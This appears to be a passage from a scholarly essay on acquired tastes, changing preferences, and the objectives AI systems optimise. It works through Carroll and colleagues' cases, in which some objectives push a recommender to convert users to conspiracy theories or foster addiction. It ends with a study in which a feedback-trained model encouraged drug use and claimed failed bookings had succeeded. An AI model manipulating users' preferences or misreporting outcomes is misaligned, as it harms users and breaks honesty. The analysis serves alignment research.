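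Many people will have no preference about whether they acquire a particular taste. If the woman says she doesn't mind whether she becomes a coffee drinker, this gives the helper no reason for or against going ahead. The helper still has to find out how bad the first cups would be for her and how likely she is to enjoy the later ones.

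## Gathering evidence about tastes a person does not yet have

A helper who wants to know whether the woman would enjoy coffee after twenty cups can ask her to predict it, ask people who already drink it, let her try a few cups, or find out what happened to people like her. None of these sources is very reliable, but many of their errors follow a pattern, so a helper can allow for some of them.

### Her own forecast

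Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. They call this projection bias. In their simplest model, a person's forecast is a mixture of her future taste and her present one:

forecast = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here u(c, s) is how much she will enjoy consuming c in her future state s, and u(c, s′) is how much she would enjoy it in her present state s′. If α is 0, she forecasts correctly, and if α is 1, she expects her tastes not to change at all.

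One experiment they describe tested this with hunger. Office workers chose a snack that they would receive either just after lunch or late in the afternoon a week later. Some were full when they chose, and others were hungry. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

Suppose the workers whose hunger would be the same on both days show what people really want, which is 78% when hungry and 26% when full. The figure for workers who were full but expected to be hungry should then have been 78%, but it was 56%. That is a shortfall of 22 points out of the 52-point difference between hungry and full, which gives an α of about 0.42. For the hungry workers who expected to be full, α is about 0.31. These estimates are rough because a percentage of people doesn't measure degree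 of enjoyment.

With an α in that range, a woman who rates a cup of coffee at −3 now and would rate it at 2 later will forecast a rating between −0.1 and 0.5. She will expect to be roughly indifferent to coffee, so she will see little reason to put up with ten unpleasant mornings. A helper could try to correct for the bias. If she forecasts 0 and α is 0.4, her later rating should be 2. But this estimate is sensitive to α. It would be 1.3 if α were 0.3 and 3 if α were 0.5.

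Economists have found similar errors outside the laboratory. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) estimate that customers are 3.95 percent more likely to return a cold-weather item if the day they ordered it was 30°F colder. Buchheim and Kolaska found that people buy more advance tickets for an outdoor cinema when the sun is shining, although the weather at the time of purchase is almost useless for predicting the weather on the day of the film.

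Such patterns may have explanations other than projection bias. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* reports that people buy more air conditioners on hot days, and notes that models of memory and attention can explain this too. A hot day may remind people that they have been meaning to buy an air conditioner. The catalogue returns are harder to explain this way, because a reminder alone wouldn't necessarily make anyone more likely to send a coat back.

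Everyone has also been hungry and cold many times. *Predicting a changing taste* (Kahneman and Snell, 1992) is closer to the coffee case. Subjects predicted how their liking for plain yogurt and short pieces of music would change, then ate the yogurt and heard the music every day for a week. Most often they predicted that they would like these things less, even when they ended up liking them more or disliking them less. The changes they predicted had little or no correlation with the changes they experienced.

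This fits badly with the claim that people at least get the direction of change right. Loewenstein and colleagues allow one possible exception, noise, which people expect to get used to but often find more irritating over time. Yogurt seems to be another. Tastes in the yogurt study were fairly stable over the week, so there was little change to predict, but the result still suggests that correcting a forecast with α could make it worse. If the woman has the direction wrong, the correction will move her forecast further in the wrong direction.

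People tend to forget what they predicted they would feel, so they may not get better at predicting with practice. According to *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, people who try to recall a forecast start from how they feel now, which makes the forecast seem more accurate than it was. Those who misremembered most were the least likely to adjust their next forecast, and reminding people of what they had actually predicted helped them learn. A helper can easily provide these reminders by keeping a record of each forecast.

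### Asking people who have lived with it

Health researchers have compared forecasts with experience for decades, because they need to know how bad it is to live with an illness. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a study that followed the same people for a year while they waited for a kidney transplant. Those who got a transplant had predicted a better quality of life than they later reported, and those who didn't had predicted a worse one.

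It would be natural to conclude that we should trust people who have experienced the condition. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, tested this with an operation that some patients can have reversed. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. They surveyed 195 patients by mail, 100 of whom had since had the colostomy reversed, and 567 members of the public over the internet. One of their measures was the time trade-off, which asks how much of their remaining life people would give up to live without the condition. Jeong and Cairns (2016), in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, list the average values:

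| Who gives the rating | Life with a colostomy | Years given up out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| Former patients | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| Members of the public | 0.63 | 3.7 |

The former patients had lived with a colostomy, yet they rated it almost exactly as people who had never had one did. Current patients have also known both conditions, since they lived without a colostomy before the operation. Mill would have had us consult people acquainted with both, but here the two groups who qualify disagree. If full health counts as 1, a year without the colostomy is worth 0.16 more than a year with it according to current patients, and 0.36 more according to former ones. Reversing a colostomy therefore looks more than twice as valuable if we ask the people who have had one reversed.

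Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered their experience. They may have relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected their lives, which would be much the same as everybody else's theory. But the two groups may also have had different experiences. Loewenstein and colleagues mention that people adapt less well when they aren't sure a situation is permanent. Patients who hoped for a reversal may never have got used to the bag, in which case their low ratings could be accurate memories of a worse time.

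Studies that follow the same people avoid this difficulty, and some do find errors of memory. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women recalled their earlier condition as worse than they had rated it at the time on seven of ten scales. Their average score for ability to carry on with work and daily activities was 72 at the time and 41 in recollection. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* followed 44 people with spinal cord injuries, who expected their health rating to rise by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose by about 0.06. They recalled a small improvement over the later part of the study, although their ratings had fallen slightly.

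Some of the disagreement may come from how people interpret the scale. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, point out that people have to decide what the numbers mean before giving a rating, and patients may decide differently from everyone else. A man on dialysis might say 0.8 and mean that he is doing well for someone on dialysis. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which more precise scales widened the gap. They also report that prompting healthy people to think about adaptation brings their ratings closer to those of patients.

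We can't correct for all this by adding a fixed amount to outsiders' ratings, because the gap between their ratings and patients' varies. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, the public rated severe bowel disease as worse than patients did (0.65 against 0.73), but the two groups agreed about mild disease. For pain the gap runs the other way. Outsiders can see a bag and imagine the embarrassment of wearing it, but they can't see back pain. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) expected a reversal for a condition with no clear outward sign, and in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* they found that pain patients rate pain as worse than other people do.

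A helper would do better to ask people about the life they are leading now. Bykvist's own-life comparison also calls for this, and it would use the current patients' figure of 0.84. The woman should therefore hear about coffee from people who drink it today, and about mornings without it from people who don't. Someone who gave up coffee ten years ago is a less reliable source about drinking it.

### The people who gave up

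But the people who drink coffee today are the ones who liked it enough to continue. Suppose 100 people take up the fiddle and 60 quit within a year. A helper surveys the 40 who still play, and 36 say they are glad they started. The helper could truthfully tell the next beginner that 90% of the players surveyed are glad they started. But the share of all 100 beginners who are glad could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the quitters are, to 96%, if all of them are.

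Asking even a few quitters would narrow this range, but asking more players would not. If the helper contacts 20 of the 60 quitters at random and 5 are glad they tried, the best estimate is that 15 of the 60 are glad, which makes the total 51 out of 100. It would be best to ask them when they quit, before they form a theory about why the fiddle didn't suit them.

How much the quitters matter depends on what they lost by starting and then stopping. It may be acceptable for 60 people to waste a few evenings and have a fiddle to sell if 36 others find something they love. The same figures would be alarming for a pursuit that people can't leave, such as parenthood. The 100 beginners also all chose to start, so they were probably more likely to enjoy it than someone whom a helper has to persuade.

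### How long a trial has to last

If the woman tried coffee herself, she would not need to rely on other people. In the fruit-buying game, one purchase revealed exactly what a fruit was worth, but a short trial of real food favours whatever people like best at first, and their tastes can change with repeated tasting. *How we learn to like* describes an experiment with breads of different saltiness. On the first day, people ate least of the bread they liked least, but by the fifth day they were eating as much of it as of their original favourite. In other studies, people at first preferred strong iced tea to weak but later changed their minds, and the sweetest soda lost the most appeal over repeated tastings.

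Most of the evidence on how long a trial should last comes from giving vegetables to young children. *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children* reports that a trial usually takes eight to ten tastings. Parents often stop sooner because they take a grimace as proof that the child really dislikes the food. The woman who stopped after three cups may have done so for the same reason.

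Repeated tasting seems to work, though not for every vegetable. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* covers seven papers that tested 7 to 14 tastings. All but one found good evidence that children ate more of the vegetable, including six months later. The exception found an effect on liking for cauliflower but none for Brussels sprouts. The results in *Improving Children's Diets by Introducing Fruits and Vegetables in Group-Based Settings* are more mixed. Most of its 13 articles report some success, but some of the gains faded, and in three studies the comparison groups also ate more vegetables.

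Measured changes in liking are modest. *Eating Veggies Is Fun!*, a pilot study of 50 participants at a YMCA in Los Angeles, used a scale from 1 ("super yucky") to 5 ("super yum"). Over four weeks, the average rating for five vegetables that participants had disliked rose from 3.1 to 3.6. Part of that rise may be due to chance, because some vegetables chosen for their low ratings on one day will have been rated unusually low that day and will rise again without any change in taste. The average for seven vegetables that participants already liked fell from 4.0 to 3.8, as chance would predict, although that fall wasn't statistically significant.

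In *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, children came to like daikon, a white radish, after as few as four servings. But liking also rose in a control group that had only small amounts of it. This may be because a few mouthfuls are enough, or because the children were getting used to being tested.

People can also become more willing to try a food without coming to like it more. *To Taste or Not to Taste* describes a preschool programme that served unfamiliar vegetables twice a week for eight months. The odds that a child would try turnip were 3.5 times as high as at a preschool without the programme, with similar results for rutabaga and beet. Yet the children liked none of the nine foods studied more than the comparison group did. A helper that treated accepted offers as evidence of liking would have wrongly concluded that the children had acquired three new tastes.

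The version of a food that someone tries also affects which taste they acquire. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* summarizes a Danish trial in which 104 young children had ten servings of artichoke purée. Intake of plain purée increased most among children who had been given it plain, both immediately and six months later, while children given a sweetened version ate more of the sweetened one. Similarly, someone who has learned to like coffee with two sugars has not yet found out whether she likes it without sugar.

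This may not apply to adults, who may be more set in their ways. But if a taste for coffee also takes around ten cups to develop, any trial long enough to be informative would also change the person's tastes. An AI system that arranges the trial is therefore also choosing what the person may come to want.

### People like her

A helper can look at what happened to similar people without changing the woman's own tastes. This avoids her projection bias, and it can include the people who gave up if someone kept track of them. But similar people may end up with quite different tastes. Kahneman and Snell found that repeated exposure made some people like a thing more and others like it less.

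An average can hide how much people differ. Suppose 60 of 100 people like her went from −3 to 2 after twenty cups, and the other 40 stayed at −3. The average is 0, though none of them is at 0. It would be more useful to tell her that she has a 60% chance of coming to enjoy coffee and a 40% chance of drinking twenty cups and still disliking it as much as before.

Pooling people's answers may make predictions of an individual's moral judgements less accurate. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They trained some models on a single participant's answers each and another on everyone's answers. The pooled model made more errors in predicting individuals, but pooling may not be the only cause, because that model was also of a different kind, a fine-tuned version of the language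 model GPT-2. A helper can't train a personal model on a taste the person hasn't acquired, so for new tastes it has to rely on evidence from other people at first.

### Change or noise

After the trial, the helper has to decide whether a different answer means a different taste, because people sometimes answer the same question differently for no good reason. Keswani and colleagues measured how often this happens in 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, they compared 60 pairs of patients who differed in things like years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so people wouldn't recognize them. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

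To separate real change from noise, they also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then checked whether the models from different sessions would make the same choices across 10,000 random pairs of patients:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two of a person's models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, her model stability is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Someone whose answers vary while her models stay much the same probably has a steady view and some trouble applying it to close cases. Someone whose models shift may have changed her mind. When the researchers split people at the median on answer stability and model stability, 147 were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both. Another 55 had unstable answers but stable models, and 49 had the reverse.

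The method only partly separates the two kinds of stability. Sixty answers are not many for estimating how someone weighs eight features, so a person who answers carelessly will also seem to change how they weigh them. That may be partly why the two kinds of stability were so closely correlated (0.65). A real shift can also have a poor cause. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and they may have worked out what mattered most to them or just been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

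Asking the same questions twice in one sitting shows roughly how often a person's answers vary without a change in taste, because tastes have little time to change in between. If the woman reverses 10% of her answers within an hour and 25% between one month and the next, the extra 15 points need another explanation. That explanation could still be a bad night's sleep rather than a change in taste, so a third session would help.

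### How well AI systems keep up

AI assistants that talk to someone for months need to notice when that person's preferences change. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HorizonBench* with 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes to be comforted with stories. Later events, including a fire at the restaurant, change what she wants, and by the time she is nervous about a radio debate, she prefers a plan with clear steps. She mentions the events but doesn't state her new preference. The assistant must choose among five replies, one of which fits her old preference.

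Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8% correct. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, and every model was above the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly. The models also scored lower on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, but only by 2.7 points on average. They made many errors on both kinds, so failing to track changes explains only part of their errors.

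The low scores, which for ten models were below the 20% expected from random guessing, partly reflect how Li and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the conversations, which removed the cases where guessing what most people want would have given the right answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant would go wrong with ordinary users, who often do want what most people want.

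A further experiment with two newer models is more relevant to tastes a person hasn't expressed. In 109 questions, the only evidence of the new preference was a life event, so the model had to infer what someone would want after such an experience. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra got 20.2% right and Gemini 4 got 51.4%. People did a simpler version of the task, in which they read about the event and picked the new preference from a list. On 36 items, the majority of three annotators chose the intended answer 83.3% of the time.

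That agreement shows that people share ideas about how a fire or a promotion changes someone, but not that the ideas are right, because another AI model invented both the events and their effects. Similarly, the public largely agrees about colostomies, but that doesn't show that its view of them is accurate.

To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be the kind of noise Keswani and colleagues found. The sample was also unusual, since 87% of participants reported jobs in data annotation or AI training. Even so, the results suggest that most new experiences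 don't change people much, and that an assistant that revised its picture of someone after every event would usually be wrong.

When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated her new preference, accuracy across 200 questions rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4. Accuracy fell when the models took notes on the conversations and answered from those notes. An assistant that suspects a user's tastes have changed can therefore often just ask her. But the woman can't report whether she likes coffee until she has drunk the twenty cups. Before then, the assistant has only her forecast and other people's experience to go on.

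## Writing each standard as an objective for an AI system

Suppose an assistant knew exactly how the woman rates coffee now, how she would rate it after each further cup, and how everything else it might do would change her tastes. Its designer would still have to choose which of those ratings the assistant should try to raise. A philosopher who picks a slightly faulty standard gets a strange verdict about a strange case, but a machine that maximizes that standard will tend to bring the case about if it scores highly.

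### Decision processes in which the person changes

AI researchers usually set out this kind of problem as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states the world can be in, such as what is in the kitchen cupboard
- a set of actions, such as brewing tea
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the action
- a reward function, which gives a number to each step.

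A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A single reward function scores every step, so it cannot represent a woman whose tastes change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward function change too. Its dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, and gives each cognitive state its own reward function. The transition rule covers θ as well as the outside world, so the system's actions can change both. A person in one cognitive state can also rate steps that happen while she is in another. For example, the woman can rate today a cup that she will drink after her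 tastes have changed. This resembles Bykvist's grid, with a row for each θ, except that a single life can pass through several rows.

Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and moods in the cognitive state, along with tastes, because the methods that infer rewards from behaviour don't separate them. Such a method might infer from a weak chess player's blunders that he wants to lose. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a person's reward function, informally, as whatever the best available method would infer from that person at that moment. A perfect method might find one true reward function behind a person's whole life, but they doubt that one exists, and expect that nobody could identify it if it did.

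The designer's choice is obvious if one policy is best by the ratings of every cognitive state θ the person could reach. Otherwise, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to decide which state's ratings count. Writing a single reward function that treats θ as one more fact about the world doesn't avoid this decision, because someone must still decide how θ should affect the reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has decided this, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, though each state may have to include the whole history leading up to it.

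### Eight objectives

Let R(θ, t) be the score the person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step t and ends in state θ_H, where H is the horizon. Σ denotes a sum over all steps. In the first seven rows, the system maximizes the expected value of the formula.

| Objective | Formula | Nearest philosophical standard |
|---|---|---|
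| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) | Bykvist's own-life comparison, moment by moment |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | Trusting the later self, as Callard does with people who aspire |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) | Holding present tastes fixed |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ over t and θ of P(θₜ = θ if the system does nothing) × R(θ, t) | Judging every possible life by the tastes of one of them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the person's cognitive states to develop as they would if the system did nothing | Own-life comparison among futures that bring the same tastes |
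| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the present step only | Serving what the person wants now |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t) for one chosen state θ* | Full-information accounts and coherent extrapolated volition |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | No single sum: every reachable self must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Bykvist's Dominance principle |

The resemblances are loose. Bykvist compares whole lives, while these objectives add up moments, a "totting-up" picture of well-being that the philosopher James Griffin criticized in 1986. The real-time, final, natural shifts and constrained real-time reward objectives also add or compare scores from different selves, so they need a common scale, which raises the same difficulties as it did for Pettigrew's averages. Initial, myopic and privileged reward avoid this problem by using only one self's scores, and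 the last objective avoids it by never comparing one self's scores with another's.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them once makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for one step turns him back. The two versions of Bob rate the system's actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
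|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Under real-time reward, Bob scores each step according to his tastes at the time. Ordinary Bob gives −100 the first time the system shows him conspiracy theories, and converted Bob gives 100 each time after that. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories totals 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it totals 100, compared with 30, and the gap grows by 90 with every further step. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, even though he would have hated the idea beforehand.

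A defender of real-time reward could reply that ordinary Bob should have given the first showing a much lower score, since it leads to so much he objects to. But if he lowers it to −10,000, converted Bob can raise his own scores to outweigh it, and ordinary Bob can then lower his score further. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and see no natural point at which the escalation would stop.

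Maximizing real-time reward can lead a system to influence a person even when the person's first self and influenced self would both rather it did nothing. In another of their examples, the first self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the influenced self gives 25 and 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, but influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the influenced self gives higher scores to both options.

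Bykvist's own-life comparison allows results like this, but it is a claim about which life is better. Letting a machine act on that claim, against the wishes of everyone the person might become, needs a further argument.

Final reward does worse, because the system converts Bob even with a horizon of one step. Once converted, Bob gives 100 to the act that converted him, while an unconverted Bob would give only 10 to being left alone. Final reward is attractive because people usually judge better in hindsight, but this assumes that nobody has manipulated their judgement.

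With initial reward, the system leaves ordinary Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stops believing them for a day, its best policy is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months what he wants might not end the lock-in, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to stay one.

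### A poet who hates being one

A system scored only by a person's original preferences can still have an incentive to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could get him started, but once he became a poet, he would hate it.

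They put his unhappiness at −10 a step. To fill in the rest, suppose that a step is a month, that ambitious Derek would give 10 to each month as a poet, and that both Dereks give 0 to any other month. Encouragement takes effect the next month, and without it he drifts back to his old life and ambition.

Over a year, the assistant can make Derek a poet for eleven months. Initial reward scores this at 110, so the assistant encourages him throughout, even though the year is worth −110 by his own ratings at the time. Because initial reward ignores changes in Derek's preferences, it gives the assistant no direct reason to cause them, but the best way to satisfy his original preferences happens to make him lose them.

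For this reason, Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive broadly. An objective creates one if every policy that scores best makes the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This includes side effects, even when the change itself doesn't improve the system's score.

Under final reward, the best policy is to encourage Derek for eleven months, keeping him miserable, and stop in the twelfth. His ambition then returns in time for the final rating, and he gives the eleven months he hated a total of 110. If the assistant encouraged him to the end, he would be a disenchanted poet and would rate the year at −110.

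Here is what the system does under each objective in the two cases, if Bob starts as his ordinary self and both cases last twelve steps.

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Converts him | Encourages him, then stops in the last month |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
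| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Has no reason either way |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| Unambiguous desirability | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Natural shifts reward was meant to avoid lock-in by using the tastes people would have developed without the system. But Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry without it, so his dream is still the standard. The myopic system is indifferent between encouraging people and not, because each month's score is fixed before its encouragement takes effect. Under two of the objectives, the system does nothing, so it leaves both men alone without anyone having to choose which self's preferences count.

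### How far ahead the system plans

Real-time reward converts Bob only when the system plans at least three steps ahead, so a shorter horizon seems like an easy remedy. It does help in two ways. A system that plans only five steps ahead can't learn a form of influence that takes ten. It also has less reason to use influence that lowers reward at first and makes up the loss only in later steps.

The coffee drinker illustrates the second. Her pleasant cups outweigh the unpleasant ones only from the fourteenth cup on, so a system maximizing real-time reward would serve her coffee if it planned over fourteen cups, but not over thirteen.

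Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases, in which a person has two possible reward functions, the change from one to the other can't be undone, and nothing happens by chance. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. The size of the initial loss in reward affects only how long the horizon must be. This incentive seems harmless when people acquire a taste for coffee, but much less so when the change makes them easy to please.

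Shortening the horizon can also make things worse, because some influence raises ratings at first but lowers them later. Suppose a reader rates ordinary news 5 each day. She rates a clickbait headline 8, but it leaves her so disillusioned that she rates everything afterwards 2. A system that plans one day ahead serves the clickbait. One that plans three days ahead takes the later drop into account, but if it is scored on only those three days, it serves news twice and clickbait on the last day, for a total of 18. If it makes a new three-day plan each morning, the clickbait is always two days away, so it keeps serving news.

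The incentive to influence people needn't steadily rise or fall as the horizon grows. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile with two to five, optimal with six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again with sixteen or more. A system can also influence people in several ways at once. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a horizon long enough to capture clickbait's drawbacks may also be long enough for a system to learn to increase its reward by making people addicted.

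Designers may not know what horizon they have chosen. A recommender that looks myopic because it picks one video at a time can approach the policy of a system that plans the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this will happen if the recommender picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session and its makers keep retraining it on the results.

There is now some evidence that the horizon matters for chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that models that seek a relationship with the user appeal most in a single interaction, which is when developers usually collect the ratings they train on, but that users grow to like models that are more functional over time. A longer horizon would therefore favour the functional models, but it would also give a system more time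 to teach people to want a companion.

### Requiring every self to agree

Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability, which I'll shorten to the unanimity objective, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits a policy π only if

EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(do nothing, θ) for every reachable θ

where EU(π, θ) is the expected total score that the person in state θ would give to everything that happens under π. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other permitted policy is better by one self's ratings and at least as good by all the others'. The test generalizes an idea of Pettigrew's about nudges, that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

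In the example that suits the test best, Taylor is stuck, unable to decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, Taylor would prefer teaching. But both of these possible future selves, and Taylor now, think that staying stuck is worst, so the test allows the assistant to push Taylor towards either career. The test doesn't require comparing how strongly the cook and the teacher feel, but without that comparison it can't choose between the two careers.

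Few cases are as convenient as Taylor's. Any showing of conspiracy theories is worse than doing nothing for ordinary Bob, and any month of poetry is worse than doing nothing for the disenchanted Derek, so each has a veto. The woman who winces at coffee also has one, unless she already gives some weight to the pleasure she would get later. *Constructive Alignment* expects that in real situations the objective would often favor doing nothing.

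The test also becomes stricter as the system becomes more powerful, because it counts the ratings of every self the system could produce. Suppose the assistant were persuasive enough to turn Taylor into someone who loves drifting and despises careers. That person would rate staying stuck above either job, so the assistant could no longer help Taylor with either, even if it had no intention of producing such a person. Similarly, the ratings of a soldier the man might never become changed the average for dentistry and gardening, but here one such self can block every alternative to staying stuck. We could exclude selves that only a malicious system would create, but that requires a judgement about which changes are legitimate, which the unanimity objective was supposed to avoid.

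### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates being nudged 100 and being left alone −100, even for days when she is tired and won't want a nudge.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions affect her state as they did his. Yet many people who want to protect Bob from the recommender would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana, though not everyone would, since she has asked to be left alone. If both reactions are right, no objective that uses only the ratings and the transition rule can be right in both cases, because it must treat Bob and Diana alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the correct objective, if there is one, may be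 impossible to identify from the formal structure.

In principle, it seems the model should have included whatever distinguishes these two cases, such as the false beliefs that conspiracy theories give Bob. A designer who had to handle only these cases could choose ordinary Bob and energetic Diana as the privileged selves. But an assistant that talks to people about their politics, hobbies and health will meet cases nobody described in advance. It needs a general rule about which kinds of influence are acceptable, and these formulas don't supply one.

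### What the model takes for granted

All of this assumes the system knows each self's reward function and how its own actions would change the person. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning both from large numbers of people, assuming that different people can share a cognitive state and would then change in the same way. The evidence on acquired tastes gives little reason for confidence in that assumption, since the same week of yogurt made some people like it more and others less. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming the system has this knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because the objectives go wrong even when the system knows everything about the person's ratings. That is a fair point about the objectives, but a real system would have these faults and also make mistakes about people.

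Natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and the unanimity objective also need a description of what happens when the system does nothing. This is easy to describe for a trainer who might send a message, but a news feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a feed based on readers' votes would show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the baseline were instead a reader's current feed, including its clickbait, then continuing to show her that feed would count as no influence.

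The model can represent wishes about one's own preferences only indirectly. Daniel, who falls asleep at the opera, wants to come to love it. He can express that only by giving high scores to actions that would change him, such as an evening at *Tosca*, but a man who just wanted to be seen there might give the same scores. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let people rate changes from one reward function to another, so that Daniel could approve of coming to love opera and Karim could object to becoming a gambler. The model also leaves out selves that nobody can become. The imagined person in coherent extrapolated volition, who knows more and thinks faster, is one of these, so her preferences count only if a designer adds her as the privileged self.

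### Proposals since 2024

Later work has mostly addressed lock-in. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) argues that once systems interact with people repeatedly, developers can no longer treat alignment as a single objective fixed during training. It describes research that scores whole sequences of events and lets the objective change as norms do.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population whose AI assistants anchor people, to varying degrees, to the preferences they showed in the past. Stronger anchoring lowered the population's utility across a range of conditions. A system that learns only from someone's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones, which is far from Pettigrew's compromise. The paper proposes that assistants update their picture of each user quickly, which may offset some of the harm. This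 should help people who are changing of their own accord. It would not help converted Bob, because an accurate, up-to-date picture of him would show that he wants more conspiracy theories.

*Constructive Alignment* keeps a single target, the person's well-being over the whole course of events, and adds limits on how a system may change someone in pursuing it. One restricts conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as short-term wants and lasting commitments. A system that helped a man earn more for his family by keeping him from ever seeing them could break this limit. Another restricts regret, requiring that the person, judging by her preferences at the end, not be too dissatisfied with what happened compared with some readily available alternative.

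On its own, the limit on regret has the same weakness as final reward, because converted Bob regrets nothing. The proposal also calls for limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, so those would have to protect him. It has one clear advantage over the eight objectives, because it explicitly restricts changing people instead of relying on the scores to discourage it. Someone still has to decide how much conflict or regret to tolerate and what counts as manipulation.

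### Influence in training and in use

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues matched their objectives to the training methods of the time. Recommenders trained to maximize engagement came closest to real-time reward. Training chatbots on human ratings resembled final reward if each word counted as a step, and myopic reward if each reply counted as one. These matches depended on strong simplifications, such as assuming the system could identify a person's cognitive state. They also didn't show that real training would produce the influence the objectives reward.

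Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by repeatedly training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model almost always behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use in therapy conversations and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

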